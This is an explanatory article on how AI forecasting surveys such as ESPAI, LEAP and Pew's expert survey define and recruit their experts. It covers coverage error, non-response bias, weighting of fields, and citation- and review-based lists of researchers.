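# Choosing the experts for AI forecasting surveys

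## What an expert forecasting panel is, and who has been asked so far

An expert forecasting survey collects predictions from people the organisers choose for their knowledge of a subject. Each person gives a date or a probability, such as the chance that an event happens by 2040. The organisers then publish a summary, often the median (the middle answer when the answers are sorted). A forecasting panel does the same with a fixed group that answers repeatedly over months or years.

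Forecasting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about when machines will reach some capability and how that will affect work, the economy and human safety. In one of the earlier results, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what probability "the best experts" gave to such an event, which leaves open who those experts are.

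The choice of experts matters more here than in most polling, because nobody can yet check the long-range answers. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, the research project behind the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the longest series of these surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she grants that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends asking anyway, because policy already rests on unstated guesses about the future, and because the answers disproved many people's assumption that nobody working in AI worried about human extinction. Her point about extinction holds even if every forecast turns out wrong, but only if the people who answered resemble the field.

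Different groups give different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its experts expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. A definition of "expert" that included more people from either group would probably have produced a different number.

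### From many answers to one number

Organisers can either fix the probability and ask for the year ("when does the chance reach 50 percent?") or fix the year and ask for the probability. AI Impacts assigns each ESPAI respondent at random to one of these forms. In the 2016 and 2023 editions, the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average curve crossed 50 percent. Reports often call that year the median estimate, though perhaps no respondent named it.

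The mean and median of a panel's answers can differ a good deal. One question in the 2024 edition was about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio gives the mean answer as 18.3 percent and the median as 10 percent. A minority with very high estimates raises the mean but barely changes the median, so organisers tend to prefer the median for lopsided answers.

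A median also hides disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a LEAP question on whether AI will by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. When opinions vary this widely, adding or dropping one group of respondents can shift the median a long way without anybody changing their mind.

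### One-off surveys and panels

ESPAI has run four times with nearly identical questions, but it is a series of one-off surveys because AI Impacts draws up a new invitation list each time. Such a series can show that the typical answer has moved, but not easily whether it moved because people revised their views or because different people replied.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys illustrates the difficulty. Portfolio reports that the year by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 2059 to 2047. ESPAI defines HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. AI Impacts reports that answers on existential risk stayed similar after the widening, which is some reassurance, but doesn't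 directly address the answers about dates.

A panel removes much of this ambiguity because each member's later answer can be compared with their earlier one. Organisers can also score members as the answers to short-range questions become known. However, some members drop out, and those who stay may grow less like their colleagues, if only because they have practised forecasting. Among the surveys below, LEAP is the only true panel.

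### Target population, sampling frame and what goes wrong between them

Survey researchers have exact terms for the gap between the people a survey is meant to describe and the people who answer it. An invented example shows how these terms relate.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, and a survey organiser wants their average estimate of the chance that some milestone is reached by 2035. These 1,000 researchers are the *target population*, the people whose views the survey is meant to represent. The organiser has no list of them all, so she uses the author lists of the national AI conference, which include 800 of them. Those 800 names are the *sampling frame*, the list from which she invites people. The other 200 researchers work at companies and do not publish.

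The 800 authors would say 30 percent on average, if all of them answered. The 200 company researchers would say 60 percent. The true average for the whole population is therefore 36 percent, and even a perfect survey of the authors would come out 6 points too low. This is *coverage error*, the error that arises because the frame leaves out part of the target population. Its size depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

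coverage error = share left out × (average on the list − average off the list) = 0.2 × (30 − 60) = −6 points

Now she sends the invitations. Half the authors are enthusiasts, who would say 40 percent on average, and half are sceptics, who would say 20 percent. Of the 400 enthusiasts 120 reply, and of the 400 sceptics only 40. The *response rate*, the share of people contacted who take the survey, is 160 out of 800, or 20 percent. The average among the 160 is 35 percent, while the 640 who stayed silent would have averaged 28.75 percent. The result is *non-response bias*, the error that arises because those who answer differ from those who were on the list and did not:

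non-response bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of respondents − average of the silent) = 0.8 × (35 − 28.75) = +5 points

The organiser publishes 35 percent. This is close to the true figure of 36 percent only because two sizeable errors happened to mostly cancel out. She cannot know this, because she sees only the 800 names, the 160 replies and the 35 percent result.

The example also shows why the response rate alone is a poor measure of quality. If only 20 enthusiasts and 20 sceptics had replied, the response rate would have been 5 percent and the average would have been 30 percent, with no non-response bias. The published figure would still have been further from the truth, because nothing would have offset the coverage error. A larger survey would not have helped either. With twice as many people in every group and the same response rates, it would have produced the same 35 percent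 from 320 answers.

### Why nobody can draw a random sample of AI experts

A researcher who wants the views of doctors can often start from a licensing register. Because it lists every doctor, each has a known chance of selection, and the researcher can calculate a margin of error with ordinary statistics. AI has no licence to practise, no compulsory professional body and no agreed qualification, so no single list covers its experts. A survey on AI and employment, for example, needs the knowledge of company engineers who train large models but may never publish, and of economists who study automation but may never have trained a model.

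Who counts as an expert also depends on the question. Perhaps a few thousand machine learning researchers are qualified to forecast a coding benchmark, but the relevant experts on wages in 2040 may be labour economists, and it is far from obvious that a machine learning conference author has any advantage over them.

Organisers therefore use a list that does exist, such as the authors at certain conferences or the staff of certain companies, to represent the field. For ESPAI, AI Impacts invites every author on its list whose contact details it can find, rather than a sample. For the 2023 edition it found 20,066 email addresses, 92 percent of those it sought, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Because everyone reachable is invited, chance in selection has little effect on who answers. Coverage error and non-response bias remain, and a conventional margin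 of error does not measure them.

A published rule for choosing the experts at least lets outsiders see who is missing. Grace criticizes a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues on this point. She writes that they chose the survey population themselves and not transparently. Her overall verdict should be treated with some caution because she is comparing a rival's work with her own, but this criticism is sound, since nobody can estimate the coverage error without a stated rule.

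The review of forecasting methods warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People presumably go into AI partly because they expect a lot from it. If so, the profession as a whole leans optimistic, and even a perfectly random sample from a complete register would too.

### The main surveys

Most of the surveys so far grew out of one project. Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Zhang then led a follow-up in 2019, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*, which invited both new respondents and some from 2016. The follow-up reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its dates are hard to compare with those from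 the other surveys. The computer scientist Toby Walsh worked separately, comparing specialists in AI and robotics with members of the public in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

ESPAI began with the two large machine learning conferences in the table, NeurIPS and ICML. The later editions added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), making six venues.

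| Survey | Year fielded | People invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Participants in conferences on AI theory and on general AI, members of the Greek AI society, the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Recent NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 |
| Walsh | 2017 | Authors at AI and robotics conferences, fellows of a robotics society | about 300 experts |
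| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Recent NeurIPS and ICML authors, some 2016 respondents | 296 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | Recent NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2023 | Recent authors at six venues | 2,778 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 1,580 |
| LEAP | 2025 on | Computer scientists, AI company staff, economists, policy researchers | about 340 experts at the start |

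The last column counts everyone who took part, but fewer people contributed to any particular result. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts sends most ESPAI questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. People rarely skipped the questions they were shown. In 2023, those who saw a standard question answered it 96 percent of the time on average, according to AI Impacts. Random assignment adds no bias, but it makes each question's estimate less precise than the total count suggests. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), whom the table leaves out.

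Published research was the main route into these surveys until 2025. Anyone who wrote a paper for the right conference could be invited, from a first-year doctoral student to the head of a laboratory, but an economist or civil servant working on AI almost never could. Müller and Bostrom's survey was a partial exception, though it pooled the answers of a national society's members with those of the world's most-cited authors. LEAP is the first survey in the table to recruit economists and policy researchers as separate groups.

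### The 2024 edition of ESPAI

AI Impacts published the most recent ESPAI results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. Removing the people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents for analysis.

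That step removed 472 replies, or 23 percent of the total. Coverage error includes people wrongly on a list as well as people missing from it, and the proportion wrongly included here appears to have been high. If the people wrongly invited were about as willing to reply as the rest, more than 4,000 of the addresses belonged to people outside the target population. Removing their replies kept their opinions out of the results, but the number of eligible researchers contacted was probably well below 19,874.

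It is harder to account for people missing from the list. According to Portfolio, the organisers think that researchers at the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. The rule for building the list has hardly changed since 2023, but it may now reach a smaller part of the field. The respondents also qualified through papers from 2023 and answered before any model of 2025 or 2026 existed, so the results don't directly show what researchers think now.

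The survey's overall forecast gives HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 edition. A separate question, about when all occupations could be automated, gave a corresponding date of 2098. The organisers do not know why the gap is so large, but suggest that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. This 56-year gap arose within a single survey of conference authors, so it is a useful benchmark for judging how much a change of respondents alters the forecasts.

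## Deciding whose views the panel should represent

Organisers have to choose a target population before drawing up a list of names. For AI surveys there are four main options: people who publish AI research, people whose research others cite most, people who build AI systems, and people whom policymakers consult. The groups overlap, and a famous scientist who still publishes while working at an AI company could belong to all four. But they differ in size, seniority and employer, so each group's median forecast measures the opinion of a different population.

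### Four definitions of an AI expert

AI Impacts defines ESPAI's population as everyone who published at one of the survey's venues in the relevant year. Each person counts once, so the result describes what a typical recent author expects. The rule is transparent, but a paper on any AI topic qualifies its author to forecast everything in the questionnaire. Someone who has only worked on image compression has as much say about the automation of surgery as someone who builds surgical robots.

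The most-cited authors are a smaller and more senior population. Citations take years to accumulate, and work that other researchers find useful receives more of them. The median forecast then describes what the field's established leaders expect. Müller and Bostrom's survey included such authors as one of its groups.

People who build AI systems may know about results that their employers have not published. The median of their answers describes what insiders expect, including any bias from their jobs and shareholdings. None of the main surveys samples only this group, probably because company staff are harder to list and reach than authors.

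The fourth definition counts people as experts if policymakers consult them. The median of their forecasts describes what a government would hear if it asked around widely and systematically. Prominent people can qualify whether or not they forecast well. If officials habitually listen to the wrong people, a panel that matches their contacts will include those same people.

Whose views the panel should represent depends on how the forecast will be used. A security agency that wants to know whether next year's models will find software flaws would do better to ask the people training those models than a cross-section of conference authors.

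### LEAP's target and its four fields

LEAP's organisers chose the fourth definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's target as the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI's progress and effects. The organisers also intend the results for business and nonprofit leaders. They reason that decision-makers already turn to experts when a technology is new and uncertain, and currently get a good deal of anecdote and speculation. A regular survey of the same sort of experts would at least show how widely they hold each view.

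Murphy and colleagues divide this population into four fields: computer scientists who research AI, economists who study its effects, professionals in the AI industry, and AI policy professionals. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy experts. A person's field depends on their current employment, so someone the organisers found through a highly cited paper counts as industry if they now work at an AI company.

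There is no register of the people policymakers consult, so the organisers approximate one using citation records, employment at leading AI companies and the staff pages of think tanks. They believe the resulting list closely matches the real group. That is plausible, but it is a judgement. One way to test it would be to compare the list with the witnesses at legislative hearings on AI.

Murphy and colleagues call the word "representative" contested and use it narrowly, to mean that after statistical adjustment the respondents resemble the people on the original invitation list in characteristics such as age, gender and continent. This is a weaker claim than representing all AI experts, or even everyone whom policymakers consult. The adjustment addresses non-response bias as far as the measured characteristics capture it. It doesn't address coverage error, because it compares respondents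 only with the people on the list.

### What each field can be expected to know

Computer scientists know how the methods work, which technical problems have proved hard to solve and what a benchmark score measures. Industry staff know about products, costs and unreleased models, though mostly their own employer's. Economists have studied how earlier technologies spread through firms and what happened to wages and productivity. Policy experts know how laws are made and what regulators can enforce.

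LEAP's questions fall into five categories. Murphy and colleagues do not assign the categories to fields, so the last column below is inferred from what each field studies.

| Kind of question | Example from LEAP | Fields best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI development | Global private investment in AI by 2030 | Industry, economics |
| Capabilities | Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Computer science, industry |
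| Adoption | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | Economics, industry |
| Impacts | Disruption of the labour market, incidents involving AI | Economics, policy |
| Scenarios | Whether progress by 2030 looks slow, moderate or rapid | All four |

LEAP's headline medians pool all four fields on every question, so an economist's forecast about a mathematics benchmark enters the same median as a machine learning professor's. Policy experts are the largest group on the panel, but none of the five question categories is specifically about laws or institutions. Policy expertise probably helps most with questions about impacts and scenarios, where a government's reaction can change the outcome.

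Industry knowledge is also harder to collect than the table suggests. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panel members skip questions because they hold insider information, so on those questions the panel loses some of the knowledge that makes company staff worth inviting.

More than a fifth of LEAP's experts work in the AI industry, which complicates Murphy and colleagues' presentation of the panel as free from the financial incentives that may distort what industry leaders say in public. These experts are answering a survey rather than promoting a product, and the organisers pay prizes for accuracy, which should help. But people who have staked their careers on AI may still expect more from it.

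### The objection that researchers are not forecasters

Understanding a technology and predicting when it will arrive are different skills. When machines will be able to do a job depends partly on research, but also on investment, chip supply and regulation. Few AI researchers study those last three or have any practice in putting probabilities on them.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who run ESPAI, accept much of this objection. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describes the respondents as experts in AI research rather than AI forecasting, who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. The survey's data support the concern. In 2023, respondents asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the difference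 must come mostly from the wording. Many of them evidently had no settled forecast.

AI Impacts replies that policy rests on guesses anyway. A trustworthy quantitative model would be better, it argues, but where none exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. It concedes that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, because their answers vary so widely, and recommends treating the results as rough estimates that show where more careful analysis is urgent.

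This is a good defence of asking informed people, but a weaker one of asking only AI researchers. Economists and policy researchers are also better informed than the average decision-maker, and they probably know more than AI researchers about wages or regulation. LEAP's organisers hope to learn whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill matters more by scoring their experts alongside a separate group of superforecasters. So far, the two groups' forecasts have mostly agreed.

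### Pew's broader population

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, defined AI experts more broadly. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) count anyone in the United States who shows expertise through work or research in AI or a related field, including people who study its ethics or sell its business applications. Brian Kennedy explains in Pew's *Q&A* that they limited the survey to US residents to compare the answers with a survey of the American public.

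To find these people, McClain and colleagues listed the authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. Two of the conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, are also ESPAI venues. Others dealt with finance, health care, government, fairness or democracy. Some were trade events with no published papers, so the researchers used the speaker lists. They also included the NeurIPS meetings of groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, because they worried that the main conferences would yield too few people from under-represented groups. They then used affiliations, email addresses and online profiles to identify and remove people who lived abroad. This left 8,377 people, and the researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

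Everyone with an address received an invitation. Two screening questions checked that respondents lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI, and 29 people failed. The final sample was 1,013 experts, and the response rate was 12 percent.

Despite the varied conferences, two thirds of the respondents worked at a college or university, while 21 percent worked at a private company and 2 percent in government. Forty percent of all respondents were students. Academics probably made up the majority because a large research conference publishes thousands of authors' names, while a trade event lists far fewer speakers. An organiser who wants a broad panel has to consider how many people each source contributes as well as how many kinds of source there are.

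McClain and colleagues did not weight the answers, because nobody knows the true make-up of the AI workforce. They say that the results represent only the experts who responded. LEAP's organisers also lacked a benchmark and used their own invitation list instead. Pew's approach avoids any claim that it can't support, but its results depend on which experts happened to reply. This matters because men outnumbered women by more than three to one, and 63 percent of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of the female experts. Pew asked mostly for opinions like this one rather than for dates or probabilities, so its survey is more informative about how experts differ than about when anything will happen.

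### A small specialist community

Some subjects, such as digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), have very few specialists. For their survey on the subject, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) found participants through research groups in the field, academic networks, AI organisations and their own professional contacts. They also approached people who had written about consciousness and the welfare of AI systems.

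Caviola and Saad recruited 67 people, of whom only 18 were digital minds researchers. Another 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and seven were professional forecasters. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise, but the pair judged their answers thoughtful enough to keep. Only two participants worked in industry.

Caviola and Saad wanted the reasoning of people who had already thought hard about digital minds, rather than a sample representing all expert opinion, and they put particular weight on the written explanations. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Self-selection may make AI researchers optimistic, and its effect is probably stronger in such a small field. The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible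 in principle at 90 percent, which may reflect who chooses to study the subject as much as what they learned from studying it.

A comparison with a broader group is partly reassuring. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey of specialists gave a 50 percent chance that the first digital mind would exist by 2050. They report that a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, produced the same year for AI systems with subjective experience. However, Caviola and Saad told the specialists to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which should make their date later. The agreement could therefore hide a real difference between the two groups.

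### Who tends to be missing

Few serving officials appear in any of these surveys. Only 2 percent of Pew's experts worked in government, too few to report separately, and ESPAI reaches officials only if they publish at its venues. LEAP's organisers drew their policy experts from think tanks and similar research centres. LEAP's list of economists does include officials, and the best-represented institutions on it include the US Census Bureau, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements. But these institutions mainly produce statistics and economic research, and their staff don't generally write or enforce AI rules. LEAP's definition treats policymakers as the audience, so it naturally leaves them off the panel. That is sensible for questions about benchmarks, but less so for questions that depend on what governments will do.

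LEAP includes few researchers from outside North America and Europe. North America accounts for 60 percent of the target, Europe for 23 percent, Asia for 14 percent and all other regions together for 3 percent. Weighting can't correct the balance, because the organisers took these percentages from their own invitation list. LEAP's industry list includes Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but one of its main sources of economists is a panel of US economists. Pew deliberately excluded everyone outside the United States. Of the 50 digital minds participants who gave a location, 42 were in the United States or Britain.

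Having few Asian-educated members could make a panel's forecasts later. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Where someone took their first degree is only a rough guide to where they work now, so we can't tell from LEAP's continental shares how large the effect would be.

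Economics is the only social science with its own place in LEAP. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists can still enter through a think tank, and the panel has members from the Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. But one LEAP question is about the share of adults who will use AI for companionship every day, and a psychologist probably knows more about that than a machine learning researcher. Another is about sales of drugs discovered with AI, yet LEAP reserves no field for people who develop drugs. Pew probably reached more social scientists outside economics, since several of the conferences it drew from were about the ethics and social effects of AI.

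### Equal weight or weight by size

When a survey's population includes several fields, the organisers must decide how much each field contributes to the overall result. LEAP's organisers give each of its four fields a quarter of the total weight. The 68 economists together count as much as the 119 policy experts, so before any other adjustment each economist counts 1.75 times as much as each policy expert.

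An alternative is to weight the fields by size, so that every expert in the population counts equally. The true sizes are unknown, and the invitation list is a poor guide to them. It contained 36 percent industry staff, 27 percent computer scientists, 21 percent economists and 16 percent policy experts, but these shares mostly reflect how many people the organisers chose to take from each source, such as five researchers from each think tank. AI companies presumably employ far more people than AI think tanks do, so weights based on a real headcount would leave the policy experts with almost no influence.

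The choice of whose views to represent can change a survey's result. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Pooling the two groups in proportion to their numbers gives about 55 percent, while weighting them equally gives about 50 percent.

Equal weighting suits a panel that aims to summarise the advice available to a policymaker, who might reasonably want to hear from each field. But the result is partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the organisers divide experts into fields. If they split policy into legal scholars and think-tank researchers and weighted all five fields equally, policy's share would rise from 25 to 40 percent. A field they don't list separately, such as psychology, has no guaranteed share.

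Economists' forecasts should arguably also count for less on a question about a mathematics benchmark than on one about wages. Organisers could vary the weights by question, but they would have to fix them before seeing any answers, or critics could reasonably suspect them of choosing weights to get the result they wanted. Publishing each field's median next to the combined one is simpler, and Murphy and colleagues do this for some questions. Forecasts differed little between fields in LEAP's first three surveys, so the choice of weights has probably not changed its main results much so far.

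## Listing computer scientists by publications and citations

Computer science is the easiest of LEAP's four fields to list experts in, because most computer scientists publish and public databases record who wrote each paper and how often others have cited it. An organiser can list everyone who published in certain venues, which produces thousands of mostly little-known researchers, or list only the few hundred most cited. ESPAI uses only publication venues. LEAP starts with citations and adds some conference authors and professors, partly because a citation ranking alone would include few young people.

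### Every author at a set of venues

Most machine learning research appears at conferences rather than in journals, so the conferences' lists of accepted papers are the closest thing the field has to a register of its researchers. AI Impacts says it chose ESPAI's six venues mainly for their reputation. Researchers widely regard NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top machine learning conferences, and JMLR as the top journal. AAAI and IJCAI rank slightly lower but cover a wider range of AI topics.

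For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published at the six venues in 2022. They looked for each author's email address in those papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. They found no address for some authors, and 1,607 of the addresses they found bounced or failed, so they could reach about 85 percent of the authors.

The 2022 edition used a much shorter list, covering only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The team wrote to a random half of them because it split the addresses equally with another survey. Since the half was random, the split made the sample smaller but no less representative.

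Using a single year of papers keeps the list current, but it makes inclusion partly luck. The list leaves out an active researcher whose only submission that year was rejected, but includes a student who helped with one accepted paper. This luck probably has little to do with a person's opinions about AI, so it should do little harm.

Missing subfields are more of a concern. None of the six venues specialises in computer vision, language or robotics, although researchers in those areas also publish at the general conferences. Grace and colleagues mention a separate 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences. Its target population, drawn from this single branch of AI, was 6,323 people, more than a quarter of the number on ESPAI's 2023 list.

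In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the six venues still leave out FAccT and AIES, which she considers the top venues for AI and ethics. Her criticism is fair for the survey's questions about social harm, because people who publish at those conferences study such harms, but it matters much less for a question about when a robot will be able to fold laundry. Adding the two conferences might not change the medians much anyway, because ESPAI counts each author equally and the ethics conferences are presumably far smaller than NeurIPS.

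### Whether the added venues changed the answers

ESPAI's forecasts moved much earlier when the survey expanded from two venues to six, possibly because of the newly included authors. Grace and colleagues checked this by separating out the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and comparing the years in which the groups' combined forecasts reached 50 percent.

For HLMI, the difference was three months. It was less than seven months for 35 of the 38 milestones compared. The exceptions were the automation of all occupations (6.3 years), beating professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

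Grace and colleagues say in one place that they compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with those from the four new venues, and in another that they compared them with the full sample. Either way, the wider list moved the HLMI date by no more than about a quarter of a year. That is the whole effect if the comparison was with the full sample, but the effect is smaller if it was with only the new authors, because they made up 42 percent of the sample.

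By their figures, the HLMI date fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the added venues explain almost none of the change. The date for automating all occupations fell by 48 years, and the venues could account for at most about six of those years.

The similarity is not very surprising, because the venues share many authors. Of the 1,895 people in the comparison who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 529 had also published at one of the four new venues. The result is good evidence that ESPAI's forecasts don't depend on which leading machine learning conferences it uses. It is weaker evidence about authors at vision, robotics or ethics conferences, who may have less in common with the people already on the list.

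### Searching an archive by subject

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They used four of arXiv's subject codes: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024, with 165,226 different authors, more than seven times as many people as on ESPAI's 2023 list. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random.

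O'Donovan and colleagues preferred arXiv to a database of journal articles because researchers in companies and the public sector also use it. They contrast their list with the one Bao and colleagues used to survey AI scientists, which came from Web of Science, an index of published research. Bao's team wrote only to corresponding authors, the people a paper names as its contacts, whereas O'Donovan's team wrote to every co-author. The response rates were almost the same, at 8 and 7.6 percent, but the two groups may still hold different opinions, since the contact for a paper is often one of its more senior authors.

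Subject codes bring in people who develop AI, scientists and engineers who apply it to their own fields, and social scientists who study it. In the survey, 75 percent of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, another 20 percent said it somewhat did, and between 5 and 6 percent answered "slightly" or "not at all". The broad codes therefore let in few people with no real connection to AI. However, a chemist who runs someone else's machine learning software every day could truthfully answer "mostly", and it is unclear whether such a person is an expert on the future of AI.

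Before the 2026 paper came out, Grace complained that the team had not been transparent about how it chose its survey population. The team had already published an earlier report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The 2026 paper gives the subject codes, the dates and the number of authors, so outsiders can now see who was eligible, and most of the complaint no longer applies. Grace also puts the response rate at 4 percent rather than 7.6 percent, counting only the 4,260 people in the final analysis instead of all 7,595 who started the survey.

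We can learn little from the two surveys about whether the arXiv list and the ESPAI list reach people with different opinions, because the surveys asked different questions. Only 3 percent of the people who told O'Donovan and colleagues their greatest worry about AI named a threat to humanity's existence. In ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 editions, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But someone who thinks extinction is 10 percent likely may still worry more about misinformation.

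### LEAP's citation lists

LEAP's target is prominent experts, so its organisers needed a way to find the best-known researchers among all these authors. They used OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers and the people who wrote them. Murphy and colleagues built their ranking in five steps:

1. Select papers that OpenAlex files under any of 42 topics in artificial intelligence and computer vision.
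2. Keep those from 2012 or later.
3. Drop any paper with fewer than 30 citations.
4. Divide each remaining paper's citations by its age in years, counting any paper younger than six months as half a year old.
5. Add up the results for each author.

The last two steps produce an age-adjusted total:

adjusted total = sum, over an author's papers, of citations ÷ (age in years, or 0.5 if the paper is younger)

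The half-year minimum avoids inflating the citation rates of papers that circulated informally before publication. For example, a paper officially published one month ago might already have 300 citations from its time as a preprint. Dividing by one twelfth of a year would give it 3,600 citations a year, more than many famous papers receive, while dividing by half a year gives 600.

Murphy and colleagues also kept the raw totals, and the two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders. For example, author A might have one ten-year-old paper with 50,000 citations, and author B three two-year-old papers with 4,000 citations each. A is far ahead on raw citations, since B has only 12,000 in total. But A's paper has averaged 5,000 citations a year, while B's papers have averaged 2,000 a year each, or 6,000 in total, so B is ahead on the adjusted measure.

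To include the field's leading researchers, LEAP's organisers took the 200 authors with the most raw citations. They then sorted the remaining authors by career stage, using the date of first publication as a substitute for age. Authors who first published up to six years ago count as early-career, those who started seven to twelve years ago as mid-career, and the rest as senior. From the early- and mid-career authors together, the organisers took the 100 with the highest adjusted totals.

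The adjustment only partly helps younger researchers, because it corrects for the age of the papers but not for how many papers someone has had time to write. An author with 30 papers that each gain 300 citations a year scores 9,000, while a newer author with six papers that each gain 1,000 a year scores 6,000. Since LEAP ranks early- and mid-career authors together, the mid-career authors probably take most of the places. Separate quotas would have guaranteed some places for the newest researchers.

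The resulting 300 people are very prominent. Among the 68 percent for whom Murphy and colleagues had figures, the median person had 137,732 citations and an h-index of 55, meaning 55 papers with at least 55 citations each. That h-index is low for such a large citation total, which suggests that many of these researchers are on the list because of a few very highly cited papers. Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University have the most people on the list.

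LEAP's organisers later needed more participants and extended the lists. The table shows how many names they sought from each source, including two that do not depend on citations.

| Source of names | First round | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw citation totals | 200 | 50 |
| Early- and mid-career authors, by adjusted citations | 100 | 100 |
| Senior authors outside the top raw totals | none | 75 |
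| Authors of top-reviewed conference papers | about 170 | none |
| Professors in leading departments | none | 80 |

The computer science list grew from 454 people to 719. Some people appear in more than one source and a few were added in other ways, so the columns do not add up exactly to these totals. LEAP uses only the first round to set the targets for weighting answers.

### Using reviewers' scores and department rankings

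Even an age-adjusted citation count takes time to build up, so it misses people whose first important paper has only just appeared. LEAP's organisers looked for such people among the lead authors of the papers that conference reviewers liked best. NeurIPS and ICLR use a website where each reviewer gives a paper a rating and also states how confident they are in that rating. A project called Paper Copilot gathers these scores. Murphy and colleagues used papers from 2021 onwards, left out those the conferences had rejected, and scored the rest as follows:

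score = sum of (rating × confidence) over all reviewers ÷ (number of reviewers)^0.9

Raising the number of reviewers to the power of 0.9 makes the divisor slightly smaller than in a plain average, so papers with more reviews get a small bonus. If every reviewer gives a rating of 8 with a confidence of 4, a paper with three reviewers scores 35.7 and a paper with five scores 37.6. This seems reasonable, because five favourable opinions are better evidence of quality than three.

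The treatment of confidence is harder to defend. Suppose three reviewers each rate a paper on an unfamiliar topic at 8, with a confidence of 3, and another three each rate a paper on a well-known topic at 6, with a confidence of 5. The unfamiliar paper scores 26.8 and the well-known one 33.5, so the paper that reviewers liked less ranks higher. Organisers could avoid this by dividing by the total confidence instead, which would give confident reviewers more influence without lowering a paper's score because its reviewers were unsure. The current formula favours work in established areas, where reviewers are more confident, which is unfortunate for a survey about the future of AI.

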